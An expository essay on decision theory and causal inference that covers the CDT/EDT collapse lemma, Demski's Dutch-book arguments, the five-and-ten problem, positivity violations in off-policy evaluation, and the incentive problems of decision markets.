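Imaging and conditioning can value the same act very differently. If an agent's causal beliefs had to match its conditional ones, the agent could check one set against the other, and a designer would have less freedom to give an untried act a bad value.

Conditional and causal evaluations must agree about an action the agent is certain it will take. This follows from a rule Sjölander describes, which statisticians call consistency, that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. If an agent is certain it will take the $5, what it thinks taking the $5 would cause must equal what it expects given that it takes the $5. The rule doesn't restrict its beliefs about taking the $10.

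### The collapse lemma

Consistency has a stronger consequence for agents that update on their own acts. This consequence comes up in Andy Egan's 2007 counterexample to CDT. Mary wants to shoot a dictator, but only if she would hit him. A certain brain lesion makes people murderous and ruins their aim, so Mary would miss if she has it, and otherwise she would hit. Suppose she gives herself a 0.1 chance of having the lesion, and thinks she would shoot with probability 0.9 if she has it and 0.01 if she doesn't. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0.

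Under CDT, shooting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. But if Mary shoots, she probably has the lesion. The probability that she would hit, given that she shoots, is 0.009/0.099, or about 0.09, which makes shooting worth about −8.2. Egan thinks she should use the causal beliefs she would have after learning that she had shot, and so should not shoot. He wanted a theory that gives this advice but still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

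Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that Egan's proposal is just EDT. The proof, which Gibbard and Harper first gave in 1978, has three premises:

- Conditional probabilities follow the ratio formula.
- If the agent does A, then S is true exactly when "S would be true if the agent did A" is true.
- The agent updates by conditioning, even on its own acts.

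Write A > S for "S would be true if the agent did A". Then

P(A > S given A) = P((A > S) and A) / P(A) = P(S and A) / P(A) = P(S given A).

An agent's causal belief after acting will therefore be the same as its conditional belief now. Fusco extends the proof to Lewis's version of CDT, in which an act brings about a chance of S rather than S itself. The lemma doesn't imply that the agent's present causal beliefs match its conditional ones. For example, Mary's probability that she would hit is 0.9 before she acts and 0.09 afterwards.

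Fusco suggests that a defender of CDT could reject the third premise for beliefs about what acts would cause. On her alternative rule, an agent that expected an act to give S some chance should believe S to that degree after the act. This rule never divides by the act's probability. An agent that was certain it would take the $5, but thought the $10 bill had a 0.9 chance of paying out if taken, would expect payment with probability 0.9 if it found itself holding the $10. But the rule has a serious drawback in Mary's case, because she would have to stay 90% confident of hitting as she pulled the trigger and ignore what her shooting reveals about the lesion.

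The proof doesn't cover zero-probability acts because it divides by P(A). A Popper function extends the proof to these acts, because S and A > S are equivalent given A and so have the same probability given A. But the axioms don't tie that probability to the agent's present causal beliefs.

### Demski's argument that CDT and EDT coincide

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, has argued that an agent's causal and conditional values should match even before it acts. His argument makes four assumptions:

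1. CDT and EDT use the same causal diagram, and its arrows fit the agent's probabilities.
2. The agent explores, so every act has at least some small positive probability.
3. The agent knows its own mixed strategy, meaning the probability with which it will take each act.
4. Nothing influences the act except that strategy.

EDT conditions on the act. CDT removes the arrows leading into the act and then conditions on it. The resulting values can differ only if the act is evidence about something that influenced it. Only the strategy influenced the act (assumption 4), and the agent already knows the strategy (assumption 3), so the act provides no new evidence about it and the values are equal.

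Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem chooses by a private random draw and knows that it will take one box with probability 0.9. The predictor has studied the agent's strategy but can't foresee the draw. The result of the draw is therefore independent of what is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more under EDT as well as CDT.

Exploration forces the agent to sometimes take the $5. To avoid this, Demski replaces the second assumption with limit conditionals. The two values agree at every step as exploration shrinks to 0, so they also agree in the limit. He cites McGee's equivalence as a sign that any reasonable way of conditioning on zero-probability acts will resemble a limit. He also cites Taylor's conditional oracles as evidence that agents can have the self-knowledge he assumes.

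Every tremble has to come from the agent's strategy, so the fourth assumption now determines which trembles are allowed. In the cosmic ray example, it excludes trembles caused by damage. If damage has a one-in-a-billion chance whichever bill the agent takes, the $10 is worth almost exactly 10 on both calculations. If damage causes the trembles instead, the two calculations disagree however unlikely the trembles are.

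Agreement between the two evaluations does not make their shared value correct, because both use the same entry for what happens when the agent takes the $10, and that entry may be wrong. Demski also concedes that he has no independent reason to think causal values for untaken acts must be limits.

### How well the assumptions hold

The first assumption fails for agents whose causal and statistical beliefs conflict. Demski thinks it unhelpful to judge decision theories on such agents, but acknowledges that a defender of either theory might say these are the cases that distinguish the two theories.

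Demski shows that approximate knowledge of one's own strategy is almost enough, but the error must be small relative to the act's probability, which is harder to achieve for rare acts. In an earlier example, an agent would take the $10 with probability 0.001 if the bills were genuine and 0.1 if they were forged. Its uncertainty about how likely it was to take the $10 spanned less than ten percentage points, but taking the $10 would have multiplied the odds of forgery by 100.

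Self-knowledge may also fail to reconcile the two theories. The idea that it could reconcile them goes back to Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" of EDT. Eells argued that a hidden cause can influence a choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent that knows these learns nothing more about the cause from its act. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) tests a version by Simon Huttegger, in which the probabilities of a state given each act move towards each other as the agent deliberates. If an act's probability reaches 0, Huttegger fills in the missing value by continuity, which amounts to a limit conditional.

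In Khan's test case, Death has an appointment with Tereza tomorrow in whichever city he predicted she would be. Surviving is worth 10, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo subtracts 1. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and y the probability that he is there given that she flees. Under EDT, staying has a value of 10x and fleeing has a value of 9 − 10y, so she prefers to stay if x + y is above 0.9. If x starts at 0.01, y starts at 0.99, and both move to 0.5 at the same rate, their sum stays at 1 and she ends up certain to stay. A deliberating CDT agent ends up undecided, with a probability of fleeing slightly below one half. Huttegger's method leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but here it matches CDT only if deliberation follows a very particular path.

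Demski's assumptions avoid this mismatch by requiring Tereza's beliefs about Death to fit the strategy she knows she has. If she were certain that she would stay, she would expect Death to be in Damascus and want to flee, so EDT would be as unstable as CDT.

Demski considers the fourth assumption the weakest. He defends it by pointing out that agents learn about causes through experiments. If something secretly steered an agent's random choices, the agent would mistake causes of its acts for effects. But *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (Demski 2017) presents a case where the assumption fails even though the problem isn't obviously unfair. A perfect predictor sends a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has struck, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Suppose payment costs 1 and the disaster costs 1,000. Given the letter, paying implies that there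 was no disaster, so it is worth −1, while refusing implies that there was one, so it is worth −1,000. EDT therefore pays, but CDT refuses because payment can't undo a disaster. Knowing its own strategy doesn't help the EDT agent, because the predictor foresees even its random draws, which links them to the letter and, through the letter, to the disaster.

Another objection involves two distant copies of a deterministic agent with the same information. If each is unsure what it will do, it should regard the two acts as perfectly correlated, but neither act can cause the other. Demski replies that by "CDT" he means a theory on which an agent controls whatever its computation controls, including the copy's act. This preserves the agreement between conditional and causal evaluations by changing CDT into a theory that Lewis and Joyce would not accept. It also leaves open whether the shared computation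 or only one agent's body trembles when both copies are certain to defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

### A Dutch book against disagreement

Demski has another argument that doesn't need the fourth assumption. He constructs a Dutch book against any CDT agent whose causal and conditional values differ for an act with positive probability. A Dutch book is a series of bets that an agent accepts one at a time, although together they guarantee a loss.

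In the earlier case, a perfect predictor has put $10 in whichever of two boxes she expects the agent to leave. Deliberation stops when each box has probability 0.5. The left box is then worth $5 causally, but $0 given that the agent takes it.

1. Before the choice, a bookie sells the agent a contract for $1. If the agent takes the left box, the contract pays the agent $5 if the box is empty and costs the agent $5 if it is full. If the agent takes the right box, the contract is void. The agent isn't choosing a box yet, so it uses its ordinary conditional probabilities. These value the contract at 0.5 × 5 = $2.50, and it buys.
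2. As the agent chooses a box, the bookie offers 50 cents to take the contract back. The agent now reasons causally. If it takes the left box, that box is equally likely to be empty or full, so the contract is worth nothing. If it takes the right box, the contract is void. Either way, it sells.

The agent has lost 50 cents whichever box it takes, and it received no new evidence between the two trades.

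An agent that foresaw the resale would refuse to buy the contract. Demski's earlier *Dutch-Booking CDT* avoids this by reversing the order. It uses a symmetric form of Tereza's problem, in which a CDT agent gives itself a 50% chance of survival while choosing. As part of its choice, the agent can pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if it survives, an expected net gain of 0.5. Immediately after choosing, it is certain that it will die, so it accepts 0.5 in return for promising to pay 3 if it survives. It loses 0.5 whether it lives or dies. Foresight doesn't help, because the bookie makes the second offer even if the agent refuses the first.

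*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example that requires only a moderately good predictor. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each and lets the buyer take at most one. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are 75% accurate. The buyer must consider at least one box at least 50% likely to contain $3, so CDT assigns buying that box an expected profit of at least 50 cents. But given that the buyer takes a box, its expected profit is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Suppose that the day before, the seller offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A CDT agent that foresees its purchase pays her, even though it could refuse both offers and lose nothing.

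Some forms of CDT avoid sure losses in related cases. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, considers a case by Arif Ahmed in which pressing a button costs $1 if a predictor foresaw it and earns $1 otherwise. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 or losing $1.50. An agent that presses and bets always loses $0.50. Schwarz finds three points where deliberation could settle, and the best is not pressing, which is worth $0.50. A version of CDT that selects the best such point therefore avoids the loss. This approach doesn't help with the two boxes, where deliberation can settle only on indecision.

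Another objection concerns agents that take an act only when a random explorer forces them to. Such an agent sells the contract as part of its preferred act, and the contract is void whenever it takes that act. The contract has value only when the explorer intervenes, and the agent may then still hold it, so the bookie has no guaranteed profit. Demski answers that CDT is a standard for every kind of agent, so the theory is at fault if it recommends the losing trades to any of them. This is a criticism of the recommendation, and it doesn't restore the guaranteed profit.

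### Why acts of probability zero are exempt

Before the choice, the contract is worth

P(act) × |causal value − conditional value|.

The most the bookie can charge for the contract is the difference between the two values multiplied by the act's probability. If the values differ by $100 and the act has a one-in-a-million probability, the contract is worth a hundredth of a cent. *Dutch-Booking CDT* therefore treats disagreement as gradually more tolerable as acts become less likely. At probability 0, the contract is worth nothing and the agent won't pay for it, even if a limit conditional or a Popper function supplies the conditional value.

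Demski considers having the bookie pay the agent to accept the contract and then charge it a larger fee to cancel. But an agent that is certain it won't perform the act expects the contract to be void, so it has no reason to cancel and keeps the bookie's payment. CDT would still rate performing the act and paying to cancel above performing it and keeping the contract. Demski finds this troubling, but it causes no loss if the agent never performs the act.

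A CDT agent that can work out its own choice therefore has to satisfy the constraint only for the act it will take, and for that act the constraint reduces to consistency. Consistency still rules out some beliefs, since the agent can't, for example, remain certain that it will take the left box when that certainty would make it expect the $10 to be in the right one. In Newcomb's problem, however, an agent that is certain it will take both boxes can believe that taking only the opaque box would have earned it nothing, and also that it gets the million given that it takes only that box. Schwarz thinks the causal belief is defensible, because an agent that already believes the opaque box is empty would knowingly be choosing an empty box.

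The exemption also allows bad estimates. An agent certain that it will take the $5 can value the $10 at −90 both causally and conditionally, or at 1 causally and −90 conditionally. It takes the $5 in either case, and no bookie can profit from how it values the $10.

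## Actions that never appear in the data

An agent that undervalues the $10 could correct its estimate using records of what happened when someone took the bill. Statisticians and engineers often use such records to estimate, for example, how a hospital's patients would do on a different drug or whether a video site's viewers would like different recommendations. But the hospital and the site have only the data their current practice produced, and if that practice never included an action, the data don't show what the action would do.

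### Positivity

Positivity, or overlap, requires every action being evaluated to have positive probability in the data for every relevant type of case. For a drug that doctors either give or withhold, the propensity score e(x) is the probability that a patient with characteristics x receives it. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, state the condition as 0 < e(x) < 1. Statisticians estimate the drug's effect by comparing average outcomes for treated and untreated patients of the same type, which they can't do if one group is empty. Many estimators need strict overlap, which keeps every e(x) between some margin η and 1 − η.

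Computer scientists apply a matching condition in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one policy to estimate how well another would do. The policy that produced the records (the logging policy) must give positive probability to every action that the policy being evaluated (the target policy) might take in the same situation. Records of an agent that always takes the $5 can therefore be used to evaluate "always take the $5", but not a policy that ever takes the $10.

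An action can be missing from the records because it had no chance of occurring or because it was rare. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a structural violation and the second a practical one. If an agent takes the $10 with probability 0.01 in each round, there is a 37% chance that it never does so in 100 rounds. Running more rounds would fix that, but not if the probability is 0.

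The records may look identical in the two cases, so an analyst has to know how they arose. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses* (2026) attributes structural violations to a badly defined target population and warns that no statistical procedure can fix them. This is good advice when doctors must never give a drug to certain patients, because those patients don't belong in the study. It is less useful for the five-and-ten problem, where an agent whose code always takes the $5 produces a structural gap even though the $10 bill was available in every round.

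### The inverse-propensity estimator

The standard way to evaluate one policy from another's records is to give more weight to actions that the target policy takes more often than the logging policy did. Write π for the target policy, π₀ for the logging policy, and xᵢ, aᵢ and rᵢ for the situation, action and reward in round i of n. The inverse-propensity estimator is

estimated value of π = (1/n) × the sum over rounds i of [π(aᵢ given xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ given xᵢ)] × rᵢ.

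Suppose the logging policy takes the $10 with probability 0.2, and does so in 20 of 100 rounds. To evaluate "always take the $10", the estimator gives each $5 round a weight of 0/0.8 = 0 and each $10 round a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is 20 × 5 × 10/100 = 10, which is correct.

Now suppose the logging policy took the $5 in all 100 rounds. Each round has weight 0/1 = 0, so the estimated value of "always take the $10" is 0. The estimator correctly values "always take the $5" at 5, so an agent that compares the two keeps taking the $5. This 0 is the same harmful default as in the original five-and-ten problem, although no programmer chose it here. An action with logging probability 0 never appears in the records, so the formula never divides by zero and the user gets no warning. A common variant, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rounds, would at least reveal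 the problem by returning 0/0.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) gives a formula for the error, in which δ(x, a) is the average reward for action a in situation x.

1. In situation x, the logging policy takes action a with probability π₀(a given x), and the average weighted reward is then [π(a given x)/π₀(a given x)] × δ(x, a).
2. Multiplying these cancels π₀. Each action that the logging policy sometimes takes therefore contributes π(a given x) × δ(x, a) to the expected estimate, as it should.
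3. An action that the logging policy never takes contributes nothing, although it contributes π(a given x) × δ(x, a) to the policy's true value.

The estimator's bias is therefore

−(the average over situations x of the sum, over unsupported actions a, of π(a given x) × δ(x, a)).

For "always take the $10", the bias is −1 × 10 = −10, however many rounds there are.

The estimator in effect assigns a reward of 0 to any untried action, so its recommendations depend on where the reward scale has its zero. If an engineer subtracts 20 from every reward, the estimate for the $5 becomes −15, while the estimate for the untried $10 stays at 0. The agent would then take the $10, but it would do the same if the bill were worthless or dangerous to take. Sachdeva and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment: shifting the rewards from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0 badly hurt the estimator's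 performance.

They also prove that unlimited data can't prevent a bad choice. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes actions missing from the data with probability 0.6, and these always earn −1, the estimator leaves out their −0.6 contribution and values the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one.

The weights can reveal such gaps. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the expected average weight equals 1 minus the probability that the target policy takes an unsupported action. The average weight is 20 × 5/100 = 1 in the records with twenty $10 rounds and 0 in the records with none. An average of 0 shows that the records contain no information about the target policy, so a careful program could refuse to give an estimate.

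### Overlap with many covariates

Statisticians also need to avoid confounding, in which something affects both the action and the outcome. They usually guard against it by comparing cases that are alike in as many recorded characteristics, or covariates, as possible. D'Amour and colleagues point out that this makes overlap harder to get, because the more an analyst knows about each case, the better she can predict which action it received.

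In the cosmic ray example, an analyst might have records of many agents, in which those with sound circuits always take the $5, and those with damaged circuits always take the $10 and pay $100 for repairs. If the analyst ignores the circuits, taking the $10 appears to be worth −$90. Looking only at agents with sound circuits avoids the confounding from circuit damage, but none of those agents ever takes the $10, so the analyst has no data on what it would be worth to them.

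D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict overlap demands a great deal when there are many covariates. If the treated and untreated groups are equally large, and the p covariates are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1, then the average difference between the groups' means is at most

√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p.

With η = 0.1, the limit is about 0.27 standard deviations for 100 covariates and 0.027 for 10,000. The two groups must be almost identical on average, which is a strong requirement when nobody assigned the treatment at random. The limit is looser if the covariates are strongly correlated.

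Strict overlap also implies that no method can predict the treatment from the covariates with accuracy above 1 − η. If the covariates include a deterministic agent's code and input, they determine its act, so this condition fails completely.

One response is to trim the data by dropping cases without adequate overlap. But if a method can predict the treatment with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of cases can have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9, so trimming to that range would discard at least nine-tenths of the data. Trimming also generally changes the question, because the answer applies only to the remaining cases.

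Overlap can also seem to be lacking when it isn't. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) considers studies that use a document's words as covariates. Redundant or irrelevant words can push estimated propensity scores close to 0 or 1 even when the true ones are moderate. Removing those words can make the estimates less extreme without changing the causal question.

### What the remedies assume

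An analyst can use a model to predict the result of an action that never appears in the data. If the records cover $1, $2 and $5 bills, and each paid its face value, a straight line through the results predicts $10 for the $10 bill. This assumes that the line continues beyond the data. If the records covered only the $5 bill, infinitely many lines would fit. Some estimators, called doubly robust, combine a model with inverse-propensity weights, but Sachdeva and colleagues show that these estimators rely entirely on the model for unsupported actions. In their experiments, the estimators did much worse when the model lacked some of the relevant input features.

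The economist Charles Manski showed how to bound a policy's value without a model, using only the range of possible outcomes. Suppose the records only cover taking the $5, and taking the $10 could pay anything from −90 to 10. Then "always take the $10" is worth between −90 and 10, and the records do not narrow that range. A policy that takes the $10 a tenth of the time and the $5 otherwise is worth between 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 90 = −4.5 and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5. These bounds are valid but often too wide to settle a choice, and someone still has to specify the worst and best outcomes.

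Koo and colleagues narrow such bounds by assuming that the expected outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance from the well-supported data. If the nearest well-supported case has expected outcome m and lies at distance d, the unknown outcome lies between m − Ld and m + Ld. If an agent measured the distance between bills as the difference in their face values and set L to 1, the expected outcome of taking the $10 would lie between 5 − 5 = 0 and 5 + 5 = 10, so the agent still wouldn't know which bill to take.

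The method captures the true effect more reliably than one that assumes the data have no gaps. Koo and colleagues ran simulations in which a policy lowered one of two correlated exposures, and counted how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. Intervals from a standard method that assumes positivity contained it between 59% and 97% of the time, depending on the setting, and didn't improve steadily with more data. Their own intervals contained it at least 95% of the time in every reported setting. Intervals from trimming contained the original effect on average 37% of the time with 500 observations and 5% with 5,000, because they narrowed around the effect for a different population.

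They then studied pesticide exposure and high blood pressure among 259 women in California's Salinas Valley. Five of the seven classes of pesticide were highly correlated, so cutting one class alone produced combinations that hardly occurred in the data. When they modelled a 20% cut in neonicotinoids alone, nearly half of cases fell outside the supported region. Using the standard method, they found a lower risk of high blood pressure for every cut of 8% or more. Using the new method, with L set to allow a difference of 15 percentage points per unit of standardised distance, they found no clear effect for cuts of 12% or more. With all seven classes cut together, at least 97% of cases stayed inside the region and the two methods' results agreed. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that it's generally impossible to tell from data whether a chosen L is large enough.

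If a gap is structural, extra causal assumptions can sometimes replace the missing data. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) tries to separate the effects of surgery from those of anaesthesia, which patients receive together. It relies on assumptions about the pathways through which each one acts.

Another approach is to ask an easier question. Edward Kennedy's *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (2017) considers what would happen if everyone's odds of treatment rose or fell by the same factor. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a patient's probability of treatment from 1% to about 1.5%, whereas the usual question supposes that this patient is certain to be treated. *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) explains that answering the new question doesn't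 require positivity. This is because a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever the factor, just as it did under the multiplying rule for deliberation. The method doesn't estimate the effect of an action that never appears in the data, so an agent that always takes the $5 can't use it to learn anything about the $10.

Engineers face the same gaps in offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent entirely on logged experience. An agent that takes whichever action has the highest estimate will tend to choose untried actions that its model overrates. When the task has several steps, that error also inflates the estimates for the steps before it. Engineers therefore restrict or penalise unsupported actions, and Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to do so for single-step choices:

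- Forbid every action that the logging policy never took.
- Give every unsupported action the lowest possible reward.
- Limit the total probability that the new policy can give to unsupported actions.

The second rule assumes that untried actions are probably bad, which makes sense if earlier engineers avoided them for good reason. It would value the $10 at −90, so it makes the self-confirming error by design. The third rule limits how much harm an unknown action can do, but doesn't estimate what the action is worth.

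In tests on image classification and credit-card data, forbidding actions worked poorly, while limiting their probability worked well. In the image tests, each label was an action. The learned policy labelled about 88% of test images correctly when the logging policy left 43% of actions unsupported, and about 85% when it left 81% unsupported. The network could probably learn from similar images for which the logging policy had tried the right label, whereas an agent that has only ever taken the $5 has no similar cases to learn from.

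The most reliable remedy is to choose some actions at random while collecting the data. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) uses new trials to fill gaps in old records. However, someone must sometimes take an action that looks worse, and rare actions produce noisy estimates. If an agent takes the $10 with probability 0.01, each round in which it does so gets a weight of 100. In an average over 100 rounds, each of those rounds adds $10 to the estimate. The estimate is right on average, but it has a 37% chance of being $0, a 37% chance of being $10 and a 26% chance of being $20 or more.

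### Forecasts about rejected options

A decision maker without useful records might ask experts what each option would lead to and pay them for accuracy. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets for this purpose. Traders forecast the result of each option, and the decision maker uses the forecasts to choose. The market then has to cancel all bets on the rejected options, because nobody ever sees what they would have led to.

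Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how this can reward lying. A company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever is more likely to make a profit according to the market forecast. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays her for improving the forecast for the chosen option. If she is honest about both, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't changed the wind forecast. If she is honest about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she believes is the worse option, and her correction to the solar forecast earns her an expected 2/9 under a standard scoring rule.

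*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, an earlier paper by Chen, Kash and colleagues, proves that a market can make honest forecasts the unique best choice for traders only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The argument resembles the division by zero. Take two experts who disagree only about an option that has no chance of being chosen. Their disagreement doesn't affect their expected payments, so any given forecast would earn either expert the same expected amount. A forecast that is best for one is therefore best for the other, and honesty can't be the unique best choice for both because their honest forecasts differ.

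If every option has some chance of being chosen, the market can divide each payment by the chosen option's probability. For an option with probability 0.01, it pays 100 times the ordinary score, but only one time in a hundred. The probability cancels out of the expected payment, as in the inverse-propensity estimator, so experts gain nothing by steering the decision. But the decision maker must sometimes choose an option she thinks is worse. Lowering the probability of such a choice raises the maximum she might have to pay, which grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

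She can avoid randomising by asking a single expert for a recommendation instead of forecasts, and paying the expert, say, a tenth of whatever the choice earns. An expert who knows that both bills are genuine would recommend the $10, since $1 is better than 50 cents. But an expert who wrongly believes that the $10 is a forgery would recommend the $5, and neither of them would discover the mistake. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking for forecasts of a proxy for the outcome. This helps only if the proxy is a good guide to each option's outcome.

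Decision markets can mislead even when every option has a good chance of being chosen. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight imagines markets on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is heads. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract on it if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin. If traders are likely to find out which way coin B lands before the close, a contract on it is worth almost $1. If it always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the contract pays. If it always lands tails, its price falls and buyers get their money back. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that coin B's price rose to 90% when a user of the prediction site Manifold ran this experiment.

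Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that such prices are biased, but says this happens only when information arrives after traders set the price and before the decision. He recommends announcing the timing of decisions just before they are made, letting insiders trade, or using prices conditional on random decisions. His advice seems workable for many decisions. The bias arises because the choice of coin B is evidence about coin B, just as taking the $10 is evidence of damage in the cosmic ray example. It does not depend on any action having probability 0.

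### Records and beliefs

Positivity concerns how the data arose, whereas the ratio formula depends on what an agent believes about its next act. Positivity can therefore fail when the ratio formula is defined, and vice versa.

| | Some records include the $10 | No records include the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent thinks it might take the $10** | The records and the ratio formula can both give a value | The ratio formula gives a value that no record of the $10 has tested |
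| **Agent is certain it will take the $5** | The records can give a value, but the ratio formula gives 0/0 | Neither gives a value |

An agent in the lower left cell might have a thousand records of other people receiving $10 for their bills. A statistician could easily use them to estimate what the $10 is worth, even if she knew that the agent would take the $5. She would have to assume that the agent's bill is like the others, and that nothing unrecorded affected both who took the $10 and what they received. If those assumptions hold, the records can supply the entry a causal model needs for an act the agent never performs. But the agent has to use the records to evaluate an intervention, because if it conditions on its own act, it could still treat its case as an exception.

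An agent in the upper right cell can have a well-defined estimate with no relevant data supporting it. For example, the Bayesian agent with a full-support prior valued the $10 at −25 because of a hypothesis its designer had added, and no record of anyone taking the bill supported that value.

The self-confirming error can arise from records as well as from beliefs. If engineers repeatedly retrain an agent on its own records, and it starts by always taking the $5, the records contain no $10 rounds. The inverse-propensity estimator therefore values the $10 at 0, so the agent keeps taking the $5 and the next set of records has no $10 rounds either. An engineer can break the cycle by making the agent take the $10 a few times, without having to change what the agent predicts about itself.
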